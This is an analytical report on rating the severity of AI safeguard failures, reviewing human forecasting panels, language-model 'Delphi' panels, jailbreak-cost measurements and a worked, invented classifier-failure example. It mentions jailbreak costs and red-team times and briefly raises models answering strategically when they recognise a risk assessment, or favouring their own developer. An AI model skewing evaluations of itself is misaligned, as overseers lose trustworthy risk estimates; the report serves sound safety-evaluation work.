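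This is the closest published question to a severity rating, because the difference between the last two rows estimates how much the risk would rise without the protections. On these figures, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the annual risk of an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, and the protections remove 0.85 of those points. Losing all of the protections would therefore add at least 850 expected deaths a year.

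The 0.4% estimate covers AI safeguards and DNA screening together, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit would be lost if only the measures against jailbreaks failed, which is a much smaller failure than losing every protection at once. A panel rating a real finding would have to estimate the effect of weakening one safeguard while the others stayed in place.

Subtracting one median from another can also misrepresent what the experts think, because the median answers may come from different people. Three invented experts show how:

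| | Without protections | With protections | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1 points |
| Expert B | 1.25% | 1.2% | 0.05 points |
| Expert C | 5% | 0.1% | 4.9 points |
| Median | 1.25% | 0.4% | 0.1 points |

The medians of the first two columns match the real survey and differ by 0.85 points, but the median expert here thinks the protections make a difference of only 0.1 points. A severity panel should therefore ask each member for both estimates, calculate the difference for each person, and combine those differences.

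The panel's forecast of AI progress quickly proved wrong. Most participants expected that AI would not match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. The institute then worked with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio to compare AI models with teams of virologists, and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the best team by April 2025. AI had probably also reached another of the hypothetical abilities, answering long questions about biological threats.

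### A laboratory trial that checked the forecasts

With the virology threshold crossed, the panel's figures implied a yearly risk of about 1.5%. But a later panel from the same institute gave a much lower estimate. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, taken after o3 had passed the threshold. The respondents' median estimate for 2028 was 0.3%, the same as the earlier baseline, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that caused at least $1 trillion in damage.

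The two panels had different members, so this does not prove that anyone changed their mind. But experts may find an AI result more alarming when they imagine it than after it has happened. They could have a good reason. Someone who expected the result after 2030 and had to imagine it in early 2026 might also have imagined AI that was much more capable in general. Once a real model had passed the test, people could see what it still couldn't do. A severity panel shouldn't reuse an old conditional estimate just because its condition has come true.

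Parry and colleagues also asked their panel to predict the results of an experiment that measured uplift directly. Active Site, a non-profit that tests AI's usefulness in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks related to building a virus. The three main tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Active Site randomly assigned the novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models from mid-2025, some of which had their biological safeguards removed.

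| Share of novices completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Whole panel's median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |

The actual shares amount to about five people in one group and four in the other, too few to rule out a modest benefit from AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which reports the trial, also pooled results across tasks. It estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, and that novices who had them probably got further through the intermediate steps. But the panel's median forecast implied about 20 successes with language models.

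Of the three groups, the virologists made the worst forecasts, although they knew the laboratory work best. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard that work is for beginners. Parry and colleagues warn that the groups were small, but the groups ranked in the same order in more than 75% of the samples the researchers redrew from the data.

Together, the institute's two studies fit the pattern in the earlier forecasting records. Participants expected AI to take years longer than it did to match experts on a written test, then greatly overestimated how much AI would help people do practical work. The panel's median forecasts imply an uplift of about 15 percentage points, but the trial found no significant uplift.

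Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. In the original survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range was much narrower the second time, but the forecasters had also seen one another's answers, so the narrowing could reflect the new evidence, conformity or both.

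The forecasters also said how different results from a repeat of the trial with newer models would change their estimates. If 25% of the novices with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it, the median forecaster would put the yearly risk of a major outbreak at 0.7%. If 50% of those with AI succeeded, the estimate would be 1.3%. A severity panel could likewise agree in advance how different test results would change its estimate of harm. Testers would then measure what a jailbreak enables, and the panel's judgment would be needed only to turn that measurement into an estimate of harm. But nobody has checked the forecasters' opinions about how skill translates into outbreaks.

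### The MIT-led Delphi

The largest panel had the broader purpose of finding out which risks from AI deserve the most attention. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 types of risk, from discrimination and fraud to AI systems pursuing goals of their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 79% of the experts completed all three. After each round, they saw how others had answered and read their reasons anonymously.

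The experts rated harm over the next five years on a five-level scale. The full scale describes ten kinds of harm at each level, three of which appear here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Up to 1,000 people affected |
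| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Up to 1 million people affected |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Over 1 million people affected, up to widespread surveillance |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | A total surveillance state, or global loss of privacy |

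For each risk they rated, the experts divided 100 percentage points among the five levels. This is more informative than choosing one level, because an expert can say that harm will probably be minor but has a 10% chance of being catastrophic. The experts did this twice for each risk, once assuming that companies and governments would continue as usual and once assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk.

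Under business as usual, the average chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigation it was still at least 10% for five, and at least 5% for all 24. The following risks were among the highest-rated:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
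| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |

A risk could reach the top level through mass death or in several other ways, including a loss of $100 billion, so these figures are not necessarily forecasts of mass death. US government agencies commonly value each death that a safety rule prevents at over $10 million. At that value, a million deaths would be equivalent to more than $10 trillion, or over a hundred times the financial threshold.

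The descriptions of the levels also don't specify whether a loss has to come from a single event or can build up over five years. Reported cybercrime losses in the United States, at nearly $21 billion a year, would pass $100 billion in that time, though only the part caused by AI should count. An expert thinking of gradual losses could reasonably give a much higher chance of catastrophe than one thinking of pandemics, even if they agreed about what will happen.

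Saeri and colleagues originally set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after pilot testing because some harms already exceeded that amount every year. They left the level below unchanged, so a loss of $50 billion fits no level. They acknowledge that the different kinds of harm at each level may not be equally bad, and that small changes to the definitions could move some risks above or below 10%.

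The way the panel was recruited could also have raised the estimates. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people through a list of experts and personal referrals, and 163 completed the survey. The rest of the panel came through professional networks and a public form on which people could nominate themselves. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

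Participants rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Specialists should know more about their subject, but they may have chosen it because it worries them. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when all the experts picked their top three concerns from the full list, but twentieth in the specialists' severity ratings. The two questions differ, but the gap suggests that the choice of raters could affect the ranking.

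The reported figures are averages, so they have the same weakness as Livermore's means. If 30 of 34 raters gave a 2% chance of catastrophe and the other four gave 70%, the average would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. The panel had no seed questions that might have shown whose answers deserved more trust.

Asking experts to divide points among five levels may also inflate small probabilities. An expert who had no idea and spread the points evenly would give catastrophe a 20% chance, and many people may be reluctant to give any level no points. This might help explain why the panel gave every risk on the list, including exposure to toxic content, at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with mitigation. Asking some experts only for the probability of catastrophe would test this explanation.

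The answers are also hard to combine because the categories overlap. For example, an AI model that helps someone build a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. If a single event lay behind all the answers, the chance could be as low as 21.5%, the figure for the highest-rated risk. Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring that the combined chance is high, but they didn't ask the experts to estimate it. Asking would have shown whether the experts accepted what their separate answers implied.

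The biological panels' yearly risks of 0.3% and 1.5% come to about 1.5% and 7% over five years. Both are well below the MIT-led panel's 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, even though the biological panels used a lower threshold for deaths. The estimates could be consistent if the MIT-led panel was thinking mainly of cyberattacks, autonomous weapons or financial losses. Some of the gap comes from comparing averages with medians, but it is too large to treat the two sets of estimates as interchangeable.

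Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. They still argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe would be intolerable under many frameworks for governing risk, and call for urgent action. A government could reasonably act on a smaller chance, but comparing the estimate with fixed limits requires a calibrated probability, which the survey doesn't provide. The ranking of risks is somewhat safer to use, though the top five had almost the same average severity, between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5.

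The comparison between business as usual and mitigation does not clearly measure how much safeguards help, because Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of mitigation short. They acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. One might have imagined better jailbreak detection and another a new international regulator. The Forecasting Research Institute's biological study is more useful on this point because it named the protections.

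### Which jobs the panels tested

The panels cover all three jobs that experts might do in rating a safeguard failure, though none of them rated an actual finding.

| Exercise | Job | Check against outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI pilot | Supplying one input to a risk model | None |
| SaferAI ransomware panel | Supplying most of the inputs to a risk model | None |
| Biological-risk study | Estimating the whole added risk | Forecast of AI ability was years too slow |
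| Laboratory-trial forecasts | Supplying an input, and estimating the whole risk | Forecast of uplift was far too high; risk estimates unchecked |
| MIT-led Delphi | Choosing severity bands | None |

The MIT-led panel's use of bands differs most from what a severity panel would do. Its members rated broad types of risk over five years, so they may have disagreed because they imagined different events. A severity panel would rate a single finding, so everyone would at least be judging the same technique, model and test results. That should remove some of the confusion, but the thresholds for different kinds of harm would still need to match.

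Using expert panels to supply inputs for risk estimates has the most practical support, because the laboratory trial exposed a large error in one input that later estimates would otherwise have used. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* also drew on a forecasting survey that the Forecasting Research Institute helped to run.

None of the panels estimated how much a particular safeguard failure would increase attackers' access to a model's dangerous abilities. SaferAI assumed attackers had full access, the biological study compared broad sets of protections, and the MIT-led team left the protections undefined. A panel rating a jailbreak would have to make that estimate first, and red teams could supply some of the evidence by testing the jailbreak against the remaining safeguards.

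## Panels made of language models

A typical three-round Delphi study takes three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), and specialists may charge several hundred dollars an hour. Developers and governments have to rate a jailbreak within days, so researchers have begun to test whether language models can replace the experts. Lorenz and Fritz reran SaferAI's ransomware study in 11 minutes for $11, using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as the panel.

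In Scalable Delphi, the organisers write a question, attach the evidence and give both to five copies of one language model, each with a persona that briefly describes the expert it should imitate. For questions about hacking, the personas are an intrusion detection specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. The copies then go through the usual Delphi rounds, giving estimates, plausible ranges and written reasons, while another copy acts as mediator and writes the summary between rounds. The organisers take the mean or median of the final estimates.

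Nobody can check an estimate of the risk itself, so Lorenz and Fritz assessed the panel's reliability by testing whether it could predict similar quantities whose values are known, make good use of evidence, and roughly agree with human experts.

### Predicting known test scores

The known quantities were AI agents' scores on three hacking benchmarks: Cybench and BountyBench, which SaferAI's panels also used, and CyberGym, in which agents write exploits for known software vulnerabilities. Lorenz and Fritz hid one agent's score, showed the panel the other agents' scores with a description of each agent, and asked it to estimate the hidden score.

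Estimates from the two most capable models Lorenz and Fritz tried, GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the actual scores and an average error of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the remaining scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. Memory probably doesn't explain the models' accuracy, because their errors were about three to four times as large when they were asked to recall Cybench scores without any context.

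The panels' stated ranges were much worse than their best guesses, containing the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz did not ask for ranges at a fixed confidence level and warn against reading them that way. But if a severity panel relied on ranges like these, the true value would often fall outside them.

This test also used a single round with no mediator, so it measured how well language models estimate scores but not whether the Delphi procedure improves their estimates.

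To see what the estimates depended on, Lorenz and Fritz repeated the test with the names and descriptions of the agents and benchmarks removed, leaving only numbers.

| Correlation with the true scores | BountyBench | Cybench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names and descriptions hidden | 0.30 | −0.22 | −0.40 |
| Everything shown | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

Guessing near the average would produce these negative figures. Removing a high score lowers the average of the rest, so the guess is slightly too low when the true score is high. The figure for BountyBench is only 0.71 here because this table compares agents within one type of task. The overall figure is higher partly because it reflects the easier discovery that agents are good at repairing flaws and bad at finding them.

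Most of the improvement came from revealing which agents were involved, while describing only the benchmark made little difference. One persona, for example, placed GPT-4o between two models whose scores it could see. The panels were using what they had learned in training about how AI models compare. That knowledge would help a severity panel judge whether a rival model could match a jailbroken one, but it would be of little use for estimating how many criminals would use a new technique.

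### Agreement with human experts

Lorenz and Fritz then reproduced three human studies. One was SaferAI's pilot on malware, which had two panels of experts. The GPT-5.1 panel's estimates differed from the first human panel's by an average of 5 percentage points. But the two human panels differed by 16.6 points, so GPT-5.1's estimates must have been at least 11.6 points from the second panel's. Opus 4.1's estimates differed from the first panel's by 12.8 points and were mostly higher.

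Another was the ransomware study, which Lorenz and Fritz cite as "Barrett et al." It is the December 2025 report by Murray and colleagues, with the authors listed in a different order. The human estimates come from the same nine experts, so the ransomware comparison does not add evidence from another human panel. Fritz is also one of the report's authors, so Lorenz and Fritz are not entirely independent of SaferAI.

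On the chances that steps of an attack would succeed, both simulated panels were close to the humans. On counts they could be far apart. These are the final medians for the most capable AI in the study:

| | Criminal groups | Attacks per group each year |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figure, without AI | 10 | 200 |
| Human experts | 30 | 400 |
| GPT-5.1 panel | 27 | 310 |
| Opus 4.1 panel | 175 | 900 |

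Multiplying the columns gives about 8,400 attacks a year for GPT-5.1 and 157,500 for Opus 4.1, nearly 19 times as many. On a scale like the nuclear regulator's, a difference that large could move a finding by a whole colour or more, even though only the language model changed. The written reasons don't help in choosing between the two figures, because both panels named the same obstacles, such as law enforcement and a saturated market.

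The third study was about how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050 under high warming, both simulated panels gave medians of about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human experts' 120. For 2300, the two simulated panels differed by a factor of 2.6. As with the ransomware counts, the panels agreed least where they had to extrapolate furthest beyond the evidence.

### The ransom question

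One gap between the simulated and human panels came from the wording of a question. According to the ransomware worksheet, 30% of victims pay, and the average payment among those who pay is $550,000. Panelists then had to estimate the average ransom across successful attacks. The human experts took this to mean the average payment when a victim pays, so their estimates started at around $550,000. In each simulated panel, four of the five personas multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question to specify victims who pay, every persona's first estimate was within 6% of $550,000.

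An organiser can reword a question and rerun a model panel the same day, which is an advantage over a human panel. But Lorenz and Fritz had human answers to compare with. An organiser who used only the Opus panel might have seen four personas agree and accepted a figure less than a third of the intended one.

The discussion made this worse. In the Opus panel, one persona had read the question as the humans did and answered $575,000. After the mediator reported that one estimate was notably higher than the rest, the persona cut its answer to $275,000, explaining, "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom." Members of human Delphi panels can also give way to the majority like this. The equivalent persona in the GPT-5.1 panel kept its answer and correctly suggested that the others were mixing the size of the ransom with the chance of payment.

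The multiplication appeared only in the Opus personas' reasoning traces, the text a model generates before its answer, and never in their written reasons. Anyone auditing a simulated panel would therefore need the traces as well as the written reasons, and even the traces may be incomplete.

### SaferAI's simulated experts

SaferAI had used simulated experts earlier because its nine risk models required thousands of estimates. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five personas and had each one break a benchmark task into steps, judge their difficulty, make a first estimate, consider what its range implied and then answer. A human cybersecurity expert checked the results for implausible values.

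Murray and colleagues compared these estimates with their human panel's on the ransomware model. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of counts and losses were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply together, the human panel's estimate of how much AI increases total damage was sometimes more than ten times the simulated one.

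Sonnet 4.5's estimates were therefore well below the human experts' estimates on some quantities where Opus 4.1's were well above them. No single correction, such as doubling every simulated count, would fix both models' estimates.

The simulated experts also varied less than the humans. The human panel's uncertainty grew as the imagined AI became more capable, which makes sense because nobody had seen such systems. But the simulated panel's uncertainty showed no clear pattern. The simulated experts sometimes expected less help from an AI that could solve a harder task, although the instructions said it could solve all the easier ones too.

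Narrow ranges can distort the expected damage even when the best guess is right. In two of the nine scenarios, one of them espionage by elite state hackers, the models implied that the AI of late 2025 would reduce the damage. The simulated experts argued that it would hinder such attackers. But they also replaced wide, lopsided starting ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones. In the earlier example of 50 criminal groups, narrowing the range from 20–500 to 40–70 would lower the average from 120 to 52, even though the most likely number stayed the same.

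SaferAI used only one round because further rounds did not improve the simulated estimates. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) cites a mathematical result that may help explain this. Under one model of how beliefs change, debate between agents with identical inputs does not raise their expected accuracy. Discussion among five copies of a model with the same evidence adds little new information, unlike discussion among human experts, who bring different experience.

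### Shared errors

Personas seem to add only a little of the variety they are meant to supply. In the ransomware study, different personas on the same language model initially differed by 2.4 percentage points per question, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. The mediator's summary reduced the first gap to 0.5 points and the second to 4.4. Replacing the specialists in the malware study with five identical superforecasters changed the estimates by only 2 to 3 points. Longer persona descriptions are unlikely to help much either. *More Is Not More* (2026) found that about 60 extra words of demographic detail added almost no diversity to simulated opinions, and that using a wider range of personas mattered more.

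A better remedy is to use models from several developers, but their errors overlap too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula converts the correlation between the models' errors into a number of independent votes:

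independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The effective number of independent models in a panel is k / (1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between them. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the effective number is about 2.2, and adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges with the same ability would almost always have been right when they agreed.

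Judging sentences is very different from estimating risk. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) used a closer task, 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes. It found that the errors of three developers' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The 0.77 probably overstates how far the models share mistakes, because every sensible forecaster has a large error in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. The human figures also come from other research, and the models were from the GPT-4o era. But newer models may not be more independent, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors.

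Shared errors also make it less effective to average the experts' distributions, the usual way to reduce overconfidence. If five personas all give a narrow range around the same wrong value, their average will also be a narrow range around that value.

Recent tests of mixed panels are more encouraging. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) reports that groups of different models gained from deliberation in four subject areas, while groups made from a single model did no better than an average of its separate answers. However, in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84% of the time, compared with 91% for the best single model. This result favours using the best model alone only if the organisers can identify it beforehand, and in the deliberation experiments the ranking changed from task to task.

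Lorenz and Fritz accept that the final spread within a simulated panel is a poor guide to uncertainty. They suggest looking at the spread before mediation and at the disagreement between language models. Doing so would have given a clear warning on the ransomware counts.

### From test scores to harm

Predicting that an AI agent will solve 30% of a set of puzzles is different from predicting what criminals will do with it. The benchmark predictions could draw on about 20 comparable results, but a panel rating a new jailbreak may have no past cases with known harm. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's researchers say their reliance on two hacking benchmarks is probably the main limitation of their approach. Some of their human experts doubted that the puzzles were relevant to the attack steps.

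Lorenz and Fritz reply that the quantities of interest have no observable true value, so any test can validate a panel only partially. Human panels have the same problem, and their seed questions also stand in for the quantities of interest. But some substitutes are closer to harm than benchmark scores are. Researchers could ask simulated panels to predict the results of new laboratory trials with novices, or next year's reported cybercrime losses, before anyone knows the answers. Human experts badly overestimated AI's benefit in one such trial, so a simulated panel that had only absorbed expert opinion would probably make the same mistake.

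Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that 22 experts at a workshop were divided on simulated panels. Some objected that the method was new and lacked evidence, but many wanted it tested because suitable human experts are scarce. The paper recommends combining simulated estimates with human oversight, partly because policymakers may not trust a rating that no person vouches for. Several of its authors work for SaferAI.

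### Models that judge their own developer

If Anthropic had used a Claude panel to rate the Fable 5 jailbreak, Claude would have been judging its own developer's safeguards. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls this a conflict of interest, because language models may favour answers that resemble their own or come from related models.

The evidence for such favouritism is mixed. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that models that handle both images and text tended to prefer their own answers. But *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) attributes about 90% of the self-preference measured in earlier experiments to the models' uncertainty about which answer was better. In *Structured but Fragile* (2026), putting a judge's own name on cyber-defence plans written by another model did not change the average score, though this test could not detect a preference for a familiar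 style.

None of these experiments asked a model to rate the severity of a failure by its own developer. A developer controls its model's training and could unintentionally lead the model to rate failures in the company's products as less severe. Jackson and colleagues add that more capable models might recognise when they are taking part in a risk assessment and answer strategically.

Excluding the developer's own models from the panel would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, although a rival's model might have the opposite bias. Hiding the developer's name could make the estimates less accurate, because the simulated panels' accuracy on benchmark scores depended heavily on being told which AI models they were assessing. Organisers could replace the name with detailed test results, but they would first have to check that the estimates remained accurate.

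The low cost of simulated panels also makes it easier to bias the results. A developer could run fifty panels with different models, personas and wordings and publish only the mildest rating, while a government could publish only the most alarming. To prevent this, the two sides would need to settle the models, personas, wordings and number of panels before the first run, and publish every result.

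## A panel rating worked through for one safeguard failure

This example and the experts' answers to it are invented. A developer's most widely used model has a classifier that should block requests for help with hacking. A researcher reports that the classifier is letting through one kind of request, and the developer repairs it and finds that the fault had lasted 30 days. The rating will determine whether the developer has to search its records for misuse, warn possible victims and let outsiders test the repair. Nobody has to decide within 90 minutes whether to switch the model off, because the classifier is working again.

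### Turning the finding into a question

If the organisers asked "How bad was the failure?", five experts could interpret that in five different ways. A better question is how many extra successful cyberattacks, each causing a loss of at least $1 million, we should expect because of the failure. The organisers would still need to settle several details of how to interpret it.

| Term | Ruling | Reason |
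|---|---|---|
| Extra | Compared with the same 30 days with a working classifier | Most attacks would have happened anyway |
| Successful attack | Someone breaks into a system and steals, locks or destroys data | Failed attempts are far more common |
| Because of the failure | The attacker used help obtained during the 30 days, in an attack up to six months later | Repairing a classifier doesn't take back code that attackers already have |
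| Expect | The average if the same 30 days could happen many times over | Answers can then be fractions |

Fractions matter because attacks this costly are rare, and an expert may think the most likely number is zero. Hanea and Nane show how small counts cause problems when experts have to give percentiles. In their example, an expert's best estimate is that one of ten healthy coral reefs will become diseased. The only lower number is zero, but giving zero as the 5th percentile implies a 5% chance of fewer than zero diseased reefs. A safeguard panel can avoid this by estimating how many extra attacks would follow from 1,000 failures like this one. An expert who answers 20 expects 0.02 extra attacks per failure.

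Counting attacks above a threshold treats a $2 million theft and a $2 billion one as equal. The organisers should therefore ask the question again with a threshold of, say, $1 billion.

### The comparison case and the evidence

The panel has to imagine the same month with a working classifier. Attackers could still have used other companies' models, including jailbroken ones. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that it cost $24 to find a reliable jailbreak for hacking requests on Grok 4.5. If Grok 4.5 could give the same help, the failure added little to what attackers could already do.

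Anthropic's draft scale compares against the tools available at the time of assessment. That works for a new jailbreak, but this panel is rating a failure that has already been repaired. If a rival released a stronger model a week after the repair, comparing with that model would wrongly lower the rating. The organisers should limit the list to tools that were available during the 30 days.

The experts also need to know what the classifier was blocking. Anthropic sets Fable 5's classifiers to block many harmless or low-risk requests as a safety margin. A fault would hardly matter if it let through only those requests, but it could matter a great deal if it let through requests for ransomware. Other safeguards, such as monitoring, may have kept working.

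The most useful evidence would come from the developer's logs. The developer could run the month's requests through the repaired classifier and see which ones it would now block. Suppose it would block 40,000, and reviewers read a random 400 of those and judge four to be clearly malicious. That suggests about 400 clearly malicious requests among the 40,000, with a plausible range of roughly 110 to 1,000. The panel would still have to judge how many of them led to harm.

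The organisers should remove the developer's proposed rating from this material to avoid anchoring the panel. They should also remove anything that answers a seed question. Hanea and Nane recommend a dry run, in which one or two specialists check the wording and estimate how long the exercise will take.

### Five answers and four bands

The severity bands are low for fewer than 0.1 expected attacks, medium for 0.1 to 1, high for 1 to 10, and critical for more than 10. After a discussion, Experts A to E privately give medians of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.3 and 20, respectively.

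| Rule for combining the medians | Result | Band |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.08 | Low |
| Geometric mean (multiply the five answers and take the fifth root) | 0.22 | Medium |
| Arithmetic mean (add them and divide by five) | 4.1 | High |

The median would be 0.08 whether Expert E said 0.4 or 4,000. Ignoring the size of an extreme answer makes sense if the answer is more likely to be a mistake than a sign of special knowledge. Colson and Cooke cite a finding by Hora and colleagues that medians work well when experts are well calibrated and independent, but that averages do better otherwise. Most experts in the classical model's studies were badly calibrated, which counts against using the median here.

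In a geometric mean, an estimate ten times too high and one ten times too low cancel out. It suits experts who have the same evidence, multiply uncertain factors together, and each make random mistakes. It fails if anyone answers zero, because the result is then zero whatever the others answer.

The arithmetic mean treats each expert as having a one-in-five chance of being right. It fits the definition of severity best, because expected harm is an average. But Expert E's answer makes up 98% of the total, and if the other four had answered zero, the mean would still be 4. One expert had a similar influence on Livermore's earthquake estimates at some sites. To bring the mean below 1, Expert E's weight would have to fall from 20% to less than 4.5%, which poor scores on seed questions could justify.

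Even 4.1 is too low as an estimate of the expected number, because it averages the experts' medians and ignores their uncertainty. Suppose each expert's uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a 95th percentile ten times the median and a 5th percentile a tenth of it. Each expert's mean is then about 2.7 times their median, and the average of the five means is about 11, which is in the critical band, so the same five experts have now produced ratings in all four bands.

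A statistician could defend any of these rules, so the organisers have to choose one before the experts answer. Otherwise the developer could argue for the median because it resists outliers, and a worried official could argue for the mean because it gives weight to disasters. The organisers also have to set the band edges in advance, since Expert C's 0.08 would be medium if the lowest edge were 0.05.

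The disagreement itself deserves more attention than the rule. The panel can break each estimate into its parts, as in these invented answers from Experts C and E:

| | Expert C | Expert E | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers who used the gap | 10 | 200 | 20 |
| Serious attempts by each | 2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Chance of getting help without being stopped | 40% | 40% | 1 |
| Added chance that an attempt succeeds | 1 point | 5 points | 5 |
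| Extra successful attacks | 0.08 | 20 | 250 |

The experts agree about the safeguard, so most of their disagreement is about the criminals. If Expert E has seen the technique for sale, the others should probably raise their estimates. If E is only assuming that knowledge of it has spread, the search of the developer's logs could test that assumption.

### Reporting a probability for each band

Instead of one band, the panel can report how likely each band is. With the same assumption about the experts' ranges, and equal weights, the answers are:

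| | Low | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 87% | 12% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Expert B | 69% | 29% | 2% | Under 1% |
| Expert C | 56% | 40% | 4% | Under 1% |
| Expert D | 22% | 59% | 19% | 1% |
| Expert E | Under 1% | 2% | 29% | 69% |
| Panel | 47% | 28% | 11% | 14% |

The arithmetic mean of the medians fell in the high band, which the panel considers the least likely of the four. Reporting a single label would have hidden the panel's view that the failure was probably minor but possibly very serious.

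People with different decisions to make can also use the same probabilities. A developer might search its logs if the chance of a high or critical failure is above 5%, while a government might withdraw a model only if the chance is at least 50%. Here the chance is 25%, so the developer would search its logs but the government would not withdraw the model. Nearly all of the 14% probability of a critical failure comes from Expert E, so the organisers should also publish each expert's row under a code name.

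The probabilities are also much less sensitive than the mean to how the analyst draws the experts' curves. The classical model usually spreads an expert's top 5% evenly up to the end of the background range, which Expert E's answers have extended to about 220 attacks. Expert A's mean would then rise from 0.05 to about 5.6, although A's answers haven't changed. A's mean would still be about 4 on a logarithmic scale, the usual choice for answers this far apart. But A's probability of more than 10 attacks can't exceed 5% on either scale, because A put the 95th percentile at 0.2.

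### Seed questions for safeguards

Red teams, developers and security companies could supply seed questions like these:

| Seed question | What it fails to test |
|---|---|
| Of 200 harmful requests in an unpublished test, how many got past the classifier? | Whether the answers were correct or useful to a criminal |
| How many hours will a red team need to break the next model's safeguards? | How long criminals would need, and how many would try |
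| What will it cost to find a jailbreak with a fixed set of automated attacks? | Attackers who use other methods |
| How many accounts will a developer report banning for hacking next quarter? | Misuse that nobody detected |
| Of ten techniques published this month, how many will a security company see criminals discussing within 30 days? | Private use, and whether discussion leads to attacks |

Some of these quantities vary enough that estimating them can separate good judges from bad ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's experts needed 10 minutes on one system and more than 7 hours on the other to find and apply a jailbreak that worked across requests for biological misuse. But the institute warns that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because it doesn't show whether the information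 is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports costs from $24 to more than $14,000 for its automated attacks. The higher figure is a lower limit because FAR.AI found no jailbreak that worked across a whole field on the two strongest models, so nobody could tell whether a hypothetical expert range of $5,000 to $50,000 for one of those models contained the true cost. The figures also depend on FAR.AI's own tools. For some models, people with expertise found about ten times as many jailbreaks.

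Organisers can't base seed questions on figures that are already public, because the experts may know them, but they can ask about the next round of tests. They also need to be sure that somebody will be able to determine the answer. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after AISI jailbroke the model, but that AISI could not verify the result. A natural seed question, whether the jailbreak would still work after the updates, would therefore have had no usable answer.

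Most of these questions concern how well safeguards hold, and Experts C and E agree on that. Both could get excellent scores and still differ 250-fold. The questions about bans and criminal discussions are closer to their dispute, but the answers to those questions are also the least reliable. A developer that looks harder for hackers will ban more accounts even if misuse hasn't changed.

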